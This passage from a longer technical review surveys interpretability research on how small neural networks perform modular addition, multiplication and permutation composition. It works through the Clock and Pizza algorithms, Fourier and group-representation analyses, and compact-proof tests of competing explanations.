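Researchers' most important advantage was knowing the right axis and the right waves in advance. The numbers under modular addition form a cyclic group, meaning that adding 1 repeatedly visits every number and returns to the start, and Fourier waves are the natural way to describe such a group. Xu names the need for this knowledge as the main limit on applying the method to language, where no one knows what the corresponding patterns would be. Even other arithmetic operations can require a different transform.

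Researchers could also list all 12,769 input pairs. This complete table makes the DFT exact, with no leakage, aliasing or edge effects, and lets them test an ablation on every possible input. By contrast, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possible three-token inputs.

Finally, the network was small and performed only one task. Because it had a single layer, the path from the embedding to the logits was short enough to follow by hand, but Nanda and colleagues still say the work required a great deal of manual effort. Larger models contain many circuits that share neurons and weights, so removing a frequency that one circuit uses could damage others.

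## 2023 to 2026: whether networks with the same spectrum run the same algorithm

Two networks can have equally clean Fourier spectra and still combine the waves differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported such a case in small transformers trained to add modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention, while Model A had every attention weight fixed at the same constant, leaving the MLP as its only nonlinear step. The embeddings of both networks lie almost perfectly on circles, and both score about 99.8% on a measure of how closely the four leading principal components match Fourier waves, so these spectra alone would not tell the networks apart. Zhong and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the two run different algorithms. They called Model B's algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had already found, the Clock, and Model A's the Pizza.

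### One pair of inputs through both algorithms

Both algorithms start by placing each number on a circle, $E_a=(\cos wa,\ \sin wa)$, with $w=2\pi k/p$ for frequency $k$ and modulus $p$. Their logits for a possible answer $c$ are

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos(w(a+b-c)),\qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The Clock multiplies entries of $E_a$ and $E_b$, which adds the two angles. The Pizza only averages the vectors:

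$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc. The average gets closer to the centre as $a$ and $b$ move apart on the circle.

Take 10 + 3 on an ordinary clock face, where each hour is 30°. The Clock adds 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the angle of 1. The logit for 1 is therefore 1, and the logits for its neighbours, 0 and 2, are 0.87. The Pizza takes three steps:

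1. Average the vectors (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). The result is (0.25, 0.07), which has length 0.26 and angle 15°.
2. Double the angle and keep the length. The vector now points at 30°.
3. Compare this vector with the direction of every possible answer. The logit for 1 is 0.26, and the logits for 0 and 2 are 0.22.

Both algorithms answer 1, but the Pizza algorithm gives that answer a much smaller lead. It fails completely for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The points for 1 and 7 average to zero, as do the points for 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the average of the pairs closest to opposite still has a length of only about 0.03.

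The Pizza algorithm's advantage is that it needs no multiplication. The function $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ never differs from $\cos 2t$ by more than 0.17, so absolute values are enough to double an angle approximately. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

### Two metrics for telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues' first metric, gradient symmetricity, compares how the logit responds to changes in the two embeddings:

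$$s_g=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S}\mathrm{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right),$$

where $S$ is a random sample of inputs and answers and sim is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The Pizza's logit depends only on $E_a+E_b$, so its gradients are identical and it scores 1. For an exact Clock, the cosine works out as $\cos(w(a-b))$, which averages zero over all pairs.

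Their second metric, distance irrelevance, uses only the logit of the right answer, $L_{a,b}$:

$$q=\frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of } \mathrm{std}(L_{a,b}\ \text{for pairs with } b-a=d)}{\mathrm{std}(L_{a,b}\ \text{for all pairs})}.$$

An exact Pizza has a distance irrelevance of 0, because $L_{a,b}$ depends only on the distance between the inputs. An exact Clock gives every pair the same $L_{a,b}$, so the formula becomes 0/0, and the score of a real Clock network depends on its imperfections. Distance irrelevance is therefore better at identifying a Pizza than a Clock.

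| | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (ordinary attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Model A is close to a Pizza on both metrics. Model B is clearly not a Pizza, but its 33% is well above the zero that an exact Clock would score.

Zhong and colleagues then cut the embeddings down to a single circle. Model A got 32.8% of the pairs right and failed on every pair whose numbers were certain distances apart, as the Pizza formula predicts. Model B's accuracy didn't depend on the distance. For Model A's isolated circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

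To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained networks whose attention was a mixture of learned and constant weights. As the learned share increased, the metrics switched fairly sharply from Pizza values to Clock values, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks fell in between, possibly because they used one algorithm for some circles and the other for the rest. These comparisons cover only networks with circular embeddings, which made up 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. In the others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

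### The nonlinear layer as numerical integration

The Pizza formula says that the MLP doubles an angle but not how 512 ReLU neurons do it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked this out for constant-attention networks with modulus 59. Each neuron has one main frequency and an input phase $\phi_i$, and its output phase is almost exactly $2\phi_i$, the relation that He and colleagues later derived from training. Leaving aside the Pizza's length factor, the neurons of one frequency together contribute

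$$\sum_i r_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}2+\phi_i\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the neuron's strength. If the phases are spread round the circle, this sum approximates an integral with an exact value:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}2+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

Each neuron acts as one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. Its phase determines the rectangle's position, its strength determines the width, and its response to the input determines the height. When Yip and colleagues checked every input to their main network, the estimate was off by an average of 3% to 5% across the network's four key frequencies.

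They also derived an error bound that can be computed without testing any inputs. They split ReLU into a linear half, which integrates to zero, and an absolute-value half, whose curve has a slope of at most 2, so at a distance $x$ from a neuron's phase, the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most $2x$. Adding up these maximum differences, plus a term for output phases that aren't exactly $2\phi_i$, gives a bound that holds for every $a$, $b$ and $c$. The time needed to compute it grows with the number of neurons, not the number of input pairs.

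A fitted spectrum only summarises outputs already computed, so it can be accurate whatever mechanism produced them. The bound does depend on the mechanism, and it would exceed 100% and guarantee nothing if the phases bunched together or if the output phases weren't double the input phases. The bounds for the main network were 48% to 70%, so the explanation passes this test, but they are more than ten times the actual errors and too loose to guarantee right answers.

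The explanation also fits some networks better than others. Of 151 networks with different random starts, 100 had the same main frequency at the input and output of every neuron. In those 100, the actual errors were below 10% for 82% of the key frequencies.

#### A Pizza with Clock logits

Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the complete logits of their main network. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the Pizza formula 86%, although constant attention should have made the network a Pizza. For the absolute-value half of the MLP alone, the Pizza formula explained 99% and the Clock formula 85%.

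The difference comes from a weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. It adds a term proportional to $-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest where the Pizza is weakest. If this term has half the weight of the main one, the factor in front of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ stays between 0.5 and 0.75 instead of ranging from 0 to 1. For 10 + 3 on the clock face it rises from 0.26 to 0.69, and for 1 + 7 from 0 to 0.5.

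Zhong and colleagues had noticed the same extra circles but thought they played little part in Model A's predictions. Their test with isolated circles could not have detected this effect on the logits, because isolating a circle removes its companion. The 99% fit of the Pizza formula therefore describes how one circle works by itself. In a complete network, several Pizzas and their companions can add up to something close to a Clock, so the form of the final logits is poor evidence of how the network computed them.

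### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, looked for what the networks have in common. They studied MLPs and both kinds of transformer, with one to four layers, and found that the input to a typical first-layer neuron is close to

$$\cos(w(a-s_a))+\cos(w(b-s_b)),$$

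where $w=2\pi f/n$ for modulus $n$ and the neuron's frequency $f$, and $s_a$ and $s_b$ are shifts. This "simple neuron" adds one wave in $a$ to one wave in $b$, without multiplying them. In the MLPs, replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted waves could leave test accuracy at 100%. Later layers of the transformers also needed waves in $a+b$.

Nanda and colleagues' quadratic formulas and McCracken and colleagues' sums of waves can both be accurate descriptions of the same neuron. Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' activations after the ReLU, while McCracken and colleagues fitted the inputs to the ReLU. Applying a ReLU to a sum of two waves creates products of those waves, which are quadratic terms.

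McCracken and colleagues interpret these neurons through the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that a number modulo 91 = 7 × 13 is determined by its remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 whose remainders are 3 and 10. Waves can encode these remainders. Over the numbers 0 to 90, a wave of frequency 13 repeats every 7 steps, so it has the same value for all numbers with the same remainder modulo 7. Such a set of numbers is called a coset.

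When the modulus is prime, no wave repeats exactly after a whole number of steps smaller than the modulus. With modulus 113, a wave of frequency 14 has a period of about 8.07, so numbers 8 apart get similar but not identical values. McCracken and colleagues call a sequence of numbers spaced this way an approximate coset. Each frequency gives high scores to one approximate coset of possible answers, and only the right answer scores high at every frequency.

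They also calculated how many frequencies this takes. If a network adds up equal waves at $m$ randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer leads all others by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For a lead of $0.1m$ at even odds, this gives four frequencies for modulus 113 and eight for modulus 113² = 12,769. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The proof by Morwani and colleagues had predicted that networks would use every possible frequency, and McCracken and colleagues found nearly all of them in MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding. Adding a learned embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

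The number of frequencies is a real prediction, but the comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is so broad that it fits every network with single-frequency neurons. Any wave followed by a ReLU is active on some approximate coset, as noted in the paper's proof. The results for modulus 66 are better evidence, because all the architectures preferred frequencies that form exact cosets. Even there, networks often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that form approximate cosets.

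### Disc and torus

Several of the same researchers make a stronger claim in a follow-up, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They argue that the Clock and Pizza networks run the same algorithm, and that the Clock as Zhong and colleagues describe it does not occur naturally. They group the neurons that share a frequency, treat each group's inputs as one point for each pair $(a,b)$, and examine what shape the points form.

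Let $\theta_a=2\pi fa/p$, and let neuron $i$ have phase $\phi_i^L$ for $a$ and $\phi_i^R$ for $b$. If the two phases are equal, the neuron's input is

$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi_i)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi_i)=X\cos\phi_i-Y\sin\phi_i,$$

where $X=\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b$ and $Y=\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b$. Every neuron in the group then receives some mixture of the same two numbers, $X$ and $Y$. These are the coordinates of the Pizza's vector sum, so the points fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the group receives all four numbers $\cos\theta_a$, $\sin\theta_a$, $\cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_b$. The points then form a torus, the surface of a ring, which keeps the positions of $a$ and $b$ separate.

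Their theorem states these two cases for random phases under three assumptions: all neurons are simple neurons, the phases for $a$ and $b$ follow the same distribution, and that distribution is not concentrated on a few values. The second assumption is plausible because $a+b=b+a$. The first rules out the Clock by assumption, since the Clock requires products of waves before the MLP and a simple neuron has none. The case against the Clock therefore depends on how well simple neurons fit real ones.

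To test this, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied PCA to one group of neurons from a Clock model and one from a Pizza model, both published by Zhong and colleagues. In both models, two directions held more than 99% of the variance and the points formed a disc. In an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, four directions each held about 25% of the variance, as a torus requires.

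In hundreds of further networks, they recorded the pair $(a,b)$ at which each neuron is most active. If a neuron's phases are equal, this pair has $a=b$. To compare the distributions of these pairs across architectures, they used a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.034 between constant and ordinary attention, and 0.172 between ordinary attention and the side-by-side MLP. The two kinds of transformer therefore have very similar distributions, although the difference is statistically significant.

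The paper's appendices weaken the claim that the networks are the same. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed gradient symmetricity for all 59³ combinations of inputs and answers, the same statistic gave 0.775 between the two kinds of attention, which they label a very strong difference. The two groups overlap, so the metric can't classify every network, but it still distinguishes them on average. The researchers also report that some first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention do receive a wave in $a+b$, and they describe attention as a weak nonlinear layer.

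### How far the network is from multiplying complex numbers

The Clock can be written as multiplication of complex numbers, because the product $z_az_b$ of two points on the unit circle has the sum of their angles. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, measured how closely the transformer analyzed by Nanda and colleagues follows this multiplication. For each of the transformer's five key frequencies, they replaced the embeddings with points in the plane of that frequency's cosine and sine, and read off the same frequency from the MLP's contribution to the logits. This gives a map $G(z_a,z_b)$ from two complex numbers to one.

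With $z_b$ fixed, exact multiplication only rotates and scales, so it turns a tiny circle of values of $z_a$ into another circle. Any other result is a distortion, which they measured with the Beltrami coefficient

$$\mu=\frac{\partial G/\partial\bar z_a}{\partial G/\partial z_a}.$$

The denominator of $\mu$ is the part of the local change that rotates and scales, and the numerator is the part that also mirrors. If $|\mu|=0$, circles stay circles. If $0<|\mu|<1$, they become ellipses with axes in the ratio $(1+|\mu|)/(1-|\mu|)$. If $|\mu|>1$, the map also reverses orientation.

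The median $|\mu|$ ranged from 0.30 to 0.45 across frequencies, and the typical ellipse was 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as wide. Orientation was reversed at 1% of the points for frequency 14 and at 21% for frequency 42. Before training, the median across the five frequencies was 0.94, close to the value of 1 for a random map of the same general type. The trained network is therefore much closer to multiplication than a random map is, but it does not multiply complex numbers.

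Fuentes and colleagues compared the network with exact multiplication and with random maps. The Pizza is a useful third comparison. It keeps the length of the average vector and doubles its angle, so a small step along the vector keeps its size and a small step across it doubles. Every small circle becomes an ellipse exactly twice as long as it is wide, so $|\mu|=1/3$ everywhere, which is close to the measured values. At frequency 14, all the reversed points also lie at or right next to pairs of opposite inputs, where the Pizza's average vector is zero. So the network in which researchers first found the Clock looks locally more like a Pizza.

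This match is suggestive but not conclusive. Frequencies 14 and 52 already had medians of 0.48 and 0.40 before training, and neither exact algorithm explains the large reversed region at frequency 42. Under the Pizza algorithm, circles should also stretch at right angles to the average vector. Fuentes and colleagues mapped the direction of stretching at every point, so they could check this with data they already have.

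The distortion has little to do with how well the network adds. Most of the drop in $|\mu|$ came in the first 1,400 passes of training, before most of the Fourier circuit had formed. Partway through training, $|\mu|$ had an absolute correlation of at most 0.026 with the right answer's lead on unseen pairs. This makes sense because the network receives only 113 separate points on each circle, and training does not directly constrain the shape of the map between them.

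### Different networks or different descriptions

The Chinese Remainder account is compatible with the Clock and the Pizza because it describes how several frequencies together single out one answer, while they describe what happens within one frequency. McCracken and colleagues treat the Clock and the Pizza as different implementations of one abstract algorithm, much as two programs can search a list in the same order but store it differently. Whether they count as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail we choose to include in the word "algorithm".

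Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues disagree with Zhong and colleagues about what the networks compute, denying that attention multiplies the waves. The evidence favours a mixture of adding and multiplying. The disc in the published Clock model shows that most of what reaches its MLP is a vector sum, as in the Pizza. But the vector sum almost vanishes for nearly opposite inputs, so a product of waves that makes up less than 1% of the variance overall could still decide the answer for those pairs. That would explain why Model B, when cut down to one circle, didn't fail at particular distances as Model A did.

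Researchers could settle the matter with an ablation that replaces a trained Clock network's attention weights with constants and leaves everything else unchanged. If attention supplies products that the network needs, errors should appear first among nearly opposite inputs. The ablations by Nanda and colleagues can't settle this question, because removing a frequency from the logits disables both a Clock and a Pizza.

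## 2023 to 2026: choosing the transform that matches the task

The DFT suits modular addition because adding a constant to the input changes only the phase of each wave, so a network can do the addition separately at each frequency. Zhao points out that the task looks like a large table in terms of its inputs but needs few coordinates in terms of waves. Multiplication, however, mixes the ordinary frequencies. For example, doubling the input turns a wave of frequency 1 into a wave of frequency 2. Researchers who study other tasks therefore need patterns that those tasks don't mix, which they can find using group theory.

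### Groups, characters and representations

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The numbers 0 to 6 form a group under addition modulo 7, where the inverse of 3 is 4. The numbers 1 to 6 form a group under multiplication modulo 7, where the inverse of 3 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves remainder 1. The six ways to reorder three objects also form a group, but in that group the order of combination matters.

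A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements, $\rho(g)\rho(h)=\rho(gh)$. For addition modulo $n$, the number $a$ can become a rotation:

$$\rho(a)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{2\pi ka}{n}&-\sin\frac{2\pi ka}{n}\\[2pt] \sin\frac{2\pi ka}{n}&\cos\frac{2\pi ka}{n}\end{pmatrix}.$$

A representation is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones. The reorderings of three objects can be represented by 3×3 matrices that shuffle the coordinates, and this representation splits into two parts. Every matrix leaves the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged, and in the plane perpendicular to it the matrices rotate and reflect a triangle. The part in the plane is irreducible and is called the standard representation. Another irreducible representation, the sign, is +1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number.

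The character $\chi$ of a representation is the trace of its matrix, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. For the rotation, it is $2\cos(2\pi ka/n)$, which is largest when the rotation is the identity, meaning it moves nothing. Other characters are also largest at the identity, so a network can use them to detect a right answer.

The Fourier transform of a function $f$ on a group is

$$\hat f(\rho)=\sum_g f(g)\,\rho(g),$$

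with one matrix of coefficients for each irreducible representation. For addition this is the DFT, apart from the sign of the phase. For three objects the matrices hold 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 numbers, as many as $f$ has values. Combining every input with a fixed element $h$ multiplies each coefficient matrix by $\rho(h)$ and never mixes two representations, which is the property that makes the DFT suit addition.

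Single-frequency neurons appear in networks trained on modular addition and also in networks trained on other commutative groups. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes a network with 1,024 neurons that adds modulo 3 and modulo 5 at once. Each neuron learned one pair of frequencies, one for each modulus.

### Why multiplication seemed to need every frequency

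Modulo a prime, the powers of a suitable number, called a generator, run through all the nonzero numbers. The powers of 3 modulo 7 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then 1 again. A number's position in this list, counted from zero, is its discrete logarithm:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying 4 by 5 modulo 7 amounts to adding their logarithms. In base 3, these are 4 and 5, which sum to 9, or 3 modulo 6. The number with logarithm 3 is 6, which is also the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. Putting the nonzero numbers in order of their logarithms turns the multiplication table modulo 7 into the addition table modulo 6, so the waves that suit the task are periodic in the logarithm.

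In that order, a cosine of one cycle takes the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5. In the usual order of the numbers 1 to 6, the same values read 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1. With a zero in front for the number 0, their DFT has amplitudes of 1.02, 1.60 and 2.62 at frequencies 1, 2 and 3. The matching sine has amplitudes of 2.44, 2.11 and 0.33. The squares of the two amplitudes add up to exactly 7 at every frequency. A similar result holds for every prime $p$ and every frequency $j$ from 1 to $p-2$:

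$$\Big|\sum_{a=1}^{p-1}e^{2\pi i j\log a/(p-1)}\,e^{-2\pi i ka/p}\Big|=\sqrt p\qquad (k=1,\dots,p-1).$$

This is a Gauss sum, so a network could multiply with a single sine-cosine pair along the logarithms and still have a perfectly flat spectrum in the ordinary DFT.

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues found such a spectrum in one-layer transformers trained on multiplication modulo 97. They applied the ordinary DFT to the embeddings and output weights, which used all frequencies about equally, with cosines stronger than sines. They concluded that multiplication requires such components at all frequencies. The excess of cosines may come partly from including zero among the inputs. If zero has a distinctive embedding, that embedding acts as a pulse at position 0, which adds an equal cosine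 at every frequency.

Another experiment by Furuta and colleagues fits the logarithmic account well. They froze parts of a network trained on one operation and trained the rest on another. An embedding learned for addition hindered multiplication. But when training data were scarce, a network that kept the inner layers learned for addition, with a new embedding and new output weights, learned multiplication faster than one trained from scratch. This makes sense if both tasks use much the same circuit and differ mainly in how they arrange the numbers round the circle. Furuta and colleagues suggested that the algorithm might be transferable.

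*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (Doshi, He and colleagues, 2024) already used the logarithmic order. It built on *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023), which gave exact weights for any task that amounts to relabelling two numbers, adding them and relabelling the sum. For multiplication, Doshi and colleagues gave each neuron weights that form a wave when the numbers are ordered by logarithm, and they treated zero separately. They then trained a network with one hidden layer on half of the pairs for modulus 97, put its weights in logarithmic order and took the DFT. After grokking, the neurons' weights were periodic in that order.

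They also conjecture that networks can learn any formula that relabelling turns into addition, and their experiments show a clear gap between such formulas and others. For example, $ab+a+b$ equals $(a+1)(b+1)-1$, so adding 1 to each input turns it into multiplication, and logarithms turn that into addition. Furuta and colleagues found that networks learn this formula.

### The Discrete-Log Clock

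Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, made the comparison between the two orders directly. The network had the same architecture and training settings as the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues used for addition, but it multiplied the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113. It grokked between 9,000 and 14,000 passes. Nguyen then computed its spectra in both orders, with 3 as the generator:

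| Measure | Usual order | Logarithmic order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding spectrum | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their power at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of a neuron's power at its strongest frequency | 5% | 93% |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when a single one dominates. It would be 0.93 if the four key frequencies were equally strong and the other 52 were absent. It would fall to the measured 0.58 if each of those 52 had about 4% of a key frequency's strength. Together they would hold only about 2% of the power, so the spectrum is sparser than the coefficient implies.

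Nguyen concludes that the network adds logarithms by rotation, and that earlier researchers missed this because they used the ordinary DFT. This is true of Furuta and colleagues, but Doshi and colleagues had already used a transform that followed the logarithms. Nguyen's contribution is to show the sparse structure in a standard transformer and to measure how much the order matters. The same structure appeared for ten primes, with four to seven key frequencies each, and in about 80% of the random starts for the prime 113.

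The ICML workshop paper reports no ablation or other intervention. Single-frequency neurons are compatible with both the Clock and Pizza algorithms, so the evidence is not enough to justify the name "Clock".

The four key frequencies, 2, 8, 47 and 56, allow a precise test of Nguyen's account. The logarithms of $c$ and $113-c$ differ by 56, half the cycle, so every wave with an even frequency has the same value at both, and only the wave of frequency 47 differs between them. If the account is correct, removing that frequency should leave each right answer $c$ tied with $113-c$ and reduce accuracy to about half.

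### Numbers without an inverse

If the modulus is not prime, multiplication can destroy information. Modulo 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 give 12, so nothing can undo multiplication by 3, and the nonzero numbers no longer form a group under multiplication. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied one-layer transformers on multiplication with non-prime moduli, mainly 165 = 3 × 5 × 11.

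They sort the numbers by their greatest common divisor with the modulus. Modulo 6, this gives the classes {1, 5}, {2, 4}, {3} and {0}. Each class is a group under multiplication, with its own identity. In {2, 4} the identity is 4, because 4 × 2 = 8 leaves remainder 2 and 4 × 4 = 16 leaves remainder 4. Every class is a group only if the modulus has no repeated prime factor. Modulo 4, for example, 2 × 2 gives 0, which is outside the class of 2.

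Chen and colleagues propose that the network first identifies the class of the product and then uses the Fourier waves of that class. In the earlier example of 4 × 3 modulo 15, the answer belongs to the class {3, 6, 9, 12}, whose identity is 6. Within this class the inverse of 12 is 3, since 12 × 3 = 36 leaves remainder 6. The network can therefore score the candidate 12 by how close the product times 3 comes to the identity.

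The embeddings fit this account. For the 80 invertible numbers modulo 165, 8 of 79 frequencies hold 97% of the power, and for the class of 3, 7 of 39 hold almost as much. For the class of 11, the figure is 4 of 7, which is weaker evidence. Each class also occupies fewer dimensions than random sets of the same size. One attention head's weights change in blocks that match the classes, while the other three heads' weights vary more finely within each class.

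Waves at the key frequencies explain 71% to 99% of the variance in the logits within a class. The figure is lowest for the invertible numbers and highest for the class {55, 110}, but that class has only two candidates, so there is only one difference between logits to explain. Chen and colleagues describe their evidence as only correlational and plan ablations. Removing the waves of one class would show whether errors stay within that class or spread to others, which might happen because the classes seem to share some frequencies.

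### Matrices or cosets

Permutations of five objects pose a harder problem, because the order of combination matters and most irreducible representations need matrices. The group has 120 elements and seven irreducible representations, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to combine two permutations $a$ and $b$, and proposed that they use this algorithm:

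1. Look up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. Give each candidate $c$ the logit $\chi(abc^{-1})$, which is largest when $c=ab$.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm is the Clock.

In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the characters of two representations, the sign and the four-dimensional standard one, explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Seven of the 128 neurons belonged to the sign representation, 119 to the standard one, and two were always off. The matrices $\rho(ab)$ could be recovered almost perfectly from the hidden activations. Removing the standard representation of $ab$ from those activations raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing the components for $a$ or $b$ alone made no difference.

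Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up and found no matrix multiplication, except for the sign, whose matrices are single numbers. Their alternative explanation is easiest to picture with five people who change seats twice. The person in seat 1 ends up in seat 5 only if the first move takes them to the seat whose occupant goes to seat 5 in the second. A neuron can check this by subtraction. Its weights give the five seats the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. One input is the value of the seat the person reaches first, and the other is minus the value of the seat whose occupant then goes to seat 5. If the inputs cancel, the two seats are the same and the person ends up in seat 5.

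The ReLU outputs zero for negative sums, so a second neuron with reversed signs responds to them. One of the two neurons is active whenever the person does not reach seat 5, and its output increases the scores of the candidates consistent with this. Twenty-five such facts, one for each pair of starting and final seats, identify any permutation.

The 24 permutations that move person 1 to seat 5 form a coset, the set produced by combining every member of a subgroup (a smaller group inside the group) with one fixed element. Stander and colleagues tested every neuron against all 156 subgroups. For each subgroup, they added up the variance of the neuron's inputs within each coset and divided by the total variance. Random weights would score about 2 or more on any subgroup worth testing. Across 128 networks for five objects and 100 for six, over 99.2% of neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup,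 and most scored below one millionth.

#### Why the same spectrum fitted both accounts

The standard representation comes from the 5×5 permutation matrix $P$, which has a 1 wherever a person in one seat moves to another and a 0 elsewhere. The 25 facts about who ends up where are the entries of $P(ab)$. A circuit that finds them separately by subtraction therefore has its Fourier power in the same representation as a circuit that multiplies two matrices. The logits can also match, since

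$$\text{number of people whom } ab \text{ and } c \text{ send to the same seat}=\mathrm{tr}\,P(abc^{-1})=1+\chi_{\text{standard}}(abc^{-1}).$$

The left side counts shared cosets, and the right side is the character that Chughtai and colleagues found. Their recovery of $\rho(ab)$ also fits both accounts, because a linear map can assemble the matrix from the separate facts. Their ablations fit both too, because they remove those facts along with the matrix. This evidence shows that the network uses the standard representation, but not how it computes the product.

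Stander and colleagues looked for interventions whose results would support the coset explanation. Reversing the signs of both inputs to every neuron left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to 0%, as expected if the neurons detect cancellation. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which does the work of both neurons in a pair, lowered the average loss from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$. They argue that the matrix multiplication explanation doesn't predict this improvement.

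#### Testing explanations with proofs

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ran the same interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not hold, and got results in the same direction. Interventions can therefore support a wrong or incomplete explanation if the correct one predicts the same changes.

Their own explanation adds a relation between neurons. In the standard representation, the five seats correspond to five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and every permutation shuffles these vectors. For each pair of vectors $b$ and $b'$, one neuron has input weights $b^{\top}\rho(x)a$ and $-a^{\top}\rho(y)b'$ and output weights $-b^{\top}\rho(z)b'$, where $x$ and $y$ are the inputs, $z$ is a candidate answer, and $a$ is now a fixed vector that all 25 neurons share. Each input weight belongs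 to a single representation and takes only five values, one per seat, so it is constant on cosets. Both earlier teams had therefore described single neurons correctly, but neither had found the relation between them.

This structure also explains why networks learn some representations more often than others. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one, even though both are four-dimensional. The smallest set of vectors that the other representation shuffles has ten vectors, so its circuit needs 10² = 100 neurons instead of 5² = 25.

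Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into guarantees of accuracy, called compact proofs:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much its right answer leads.
3. Find an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the input pairs for which the lead is larger than that limit. The real network must answer these correctly.

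In the idealised network every input pair has the same lead, so checking one pair is enough. The whole procedure took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. Across 100 networks, the new explanation guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%, with nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Many of the networks where it failed visibly departed from the explanation, for example by missing pairs of vectors. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. Chughtai and colleagues' account does not explain how the ReLUs multiply matrices, and Wu and colleagues could not obtain a useful guarantee from it either.

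A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset explanation, because the proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves unspecified. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. High guarantees are much stronger evidence, and for about half the networks they make the combined account the best supported of the three. For the other half, nobody has yet shown a complete mechanism.

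### Flat spectra and chance sparsity

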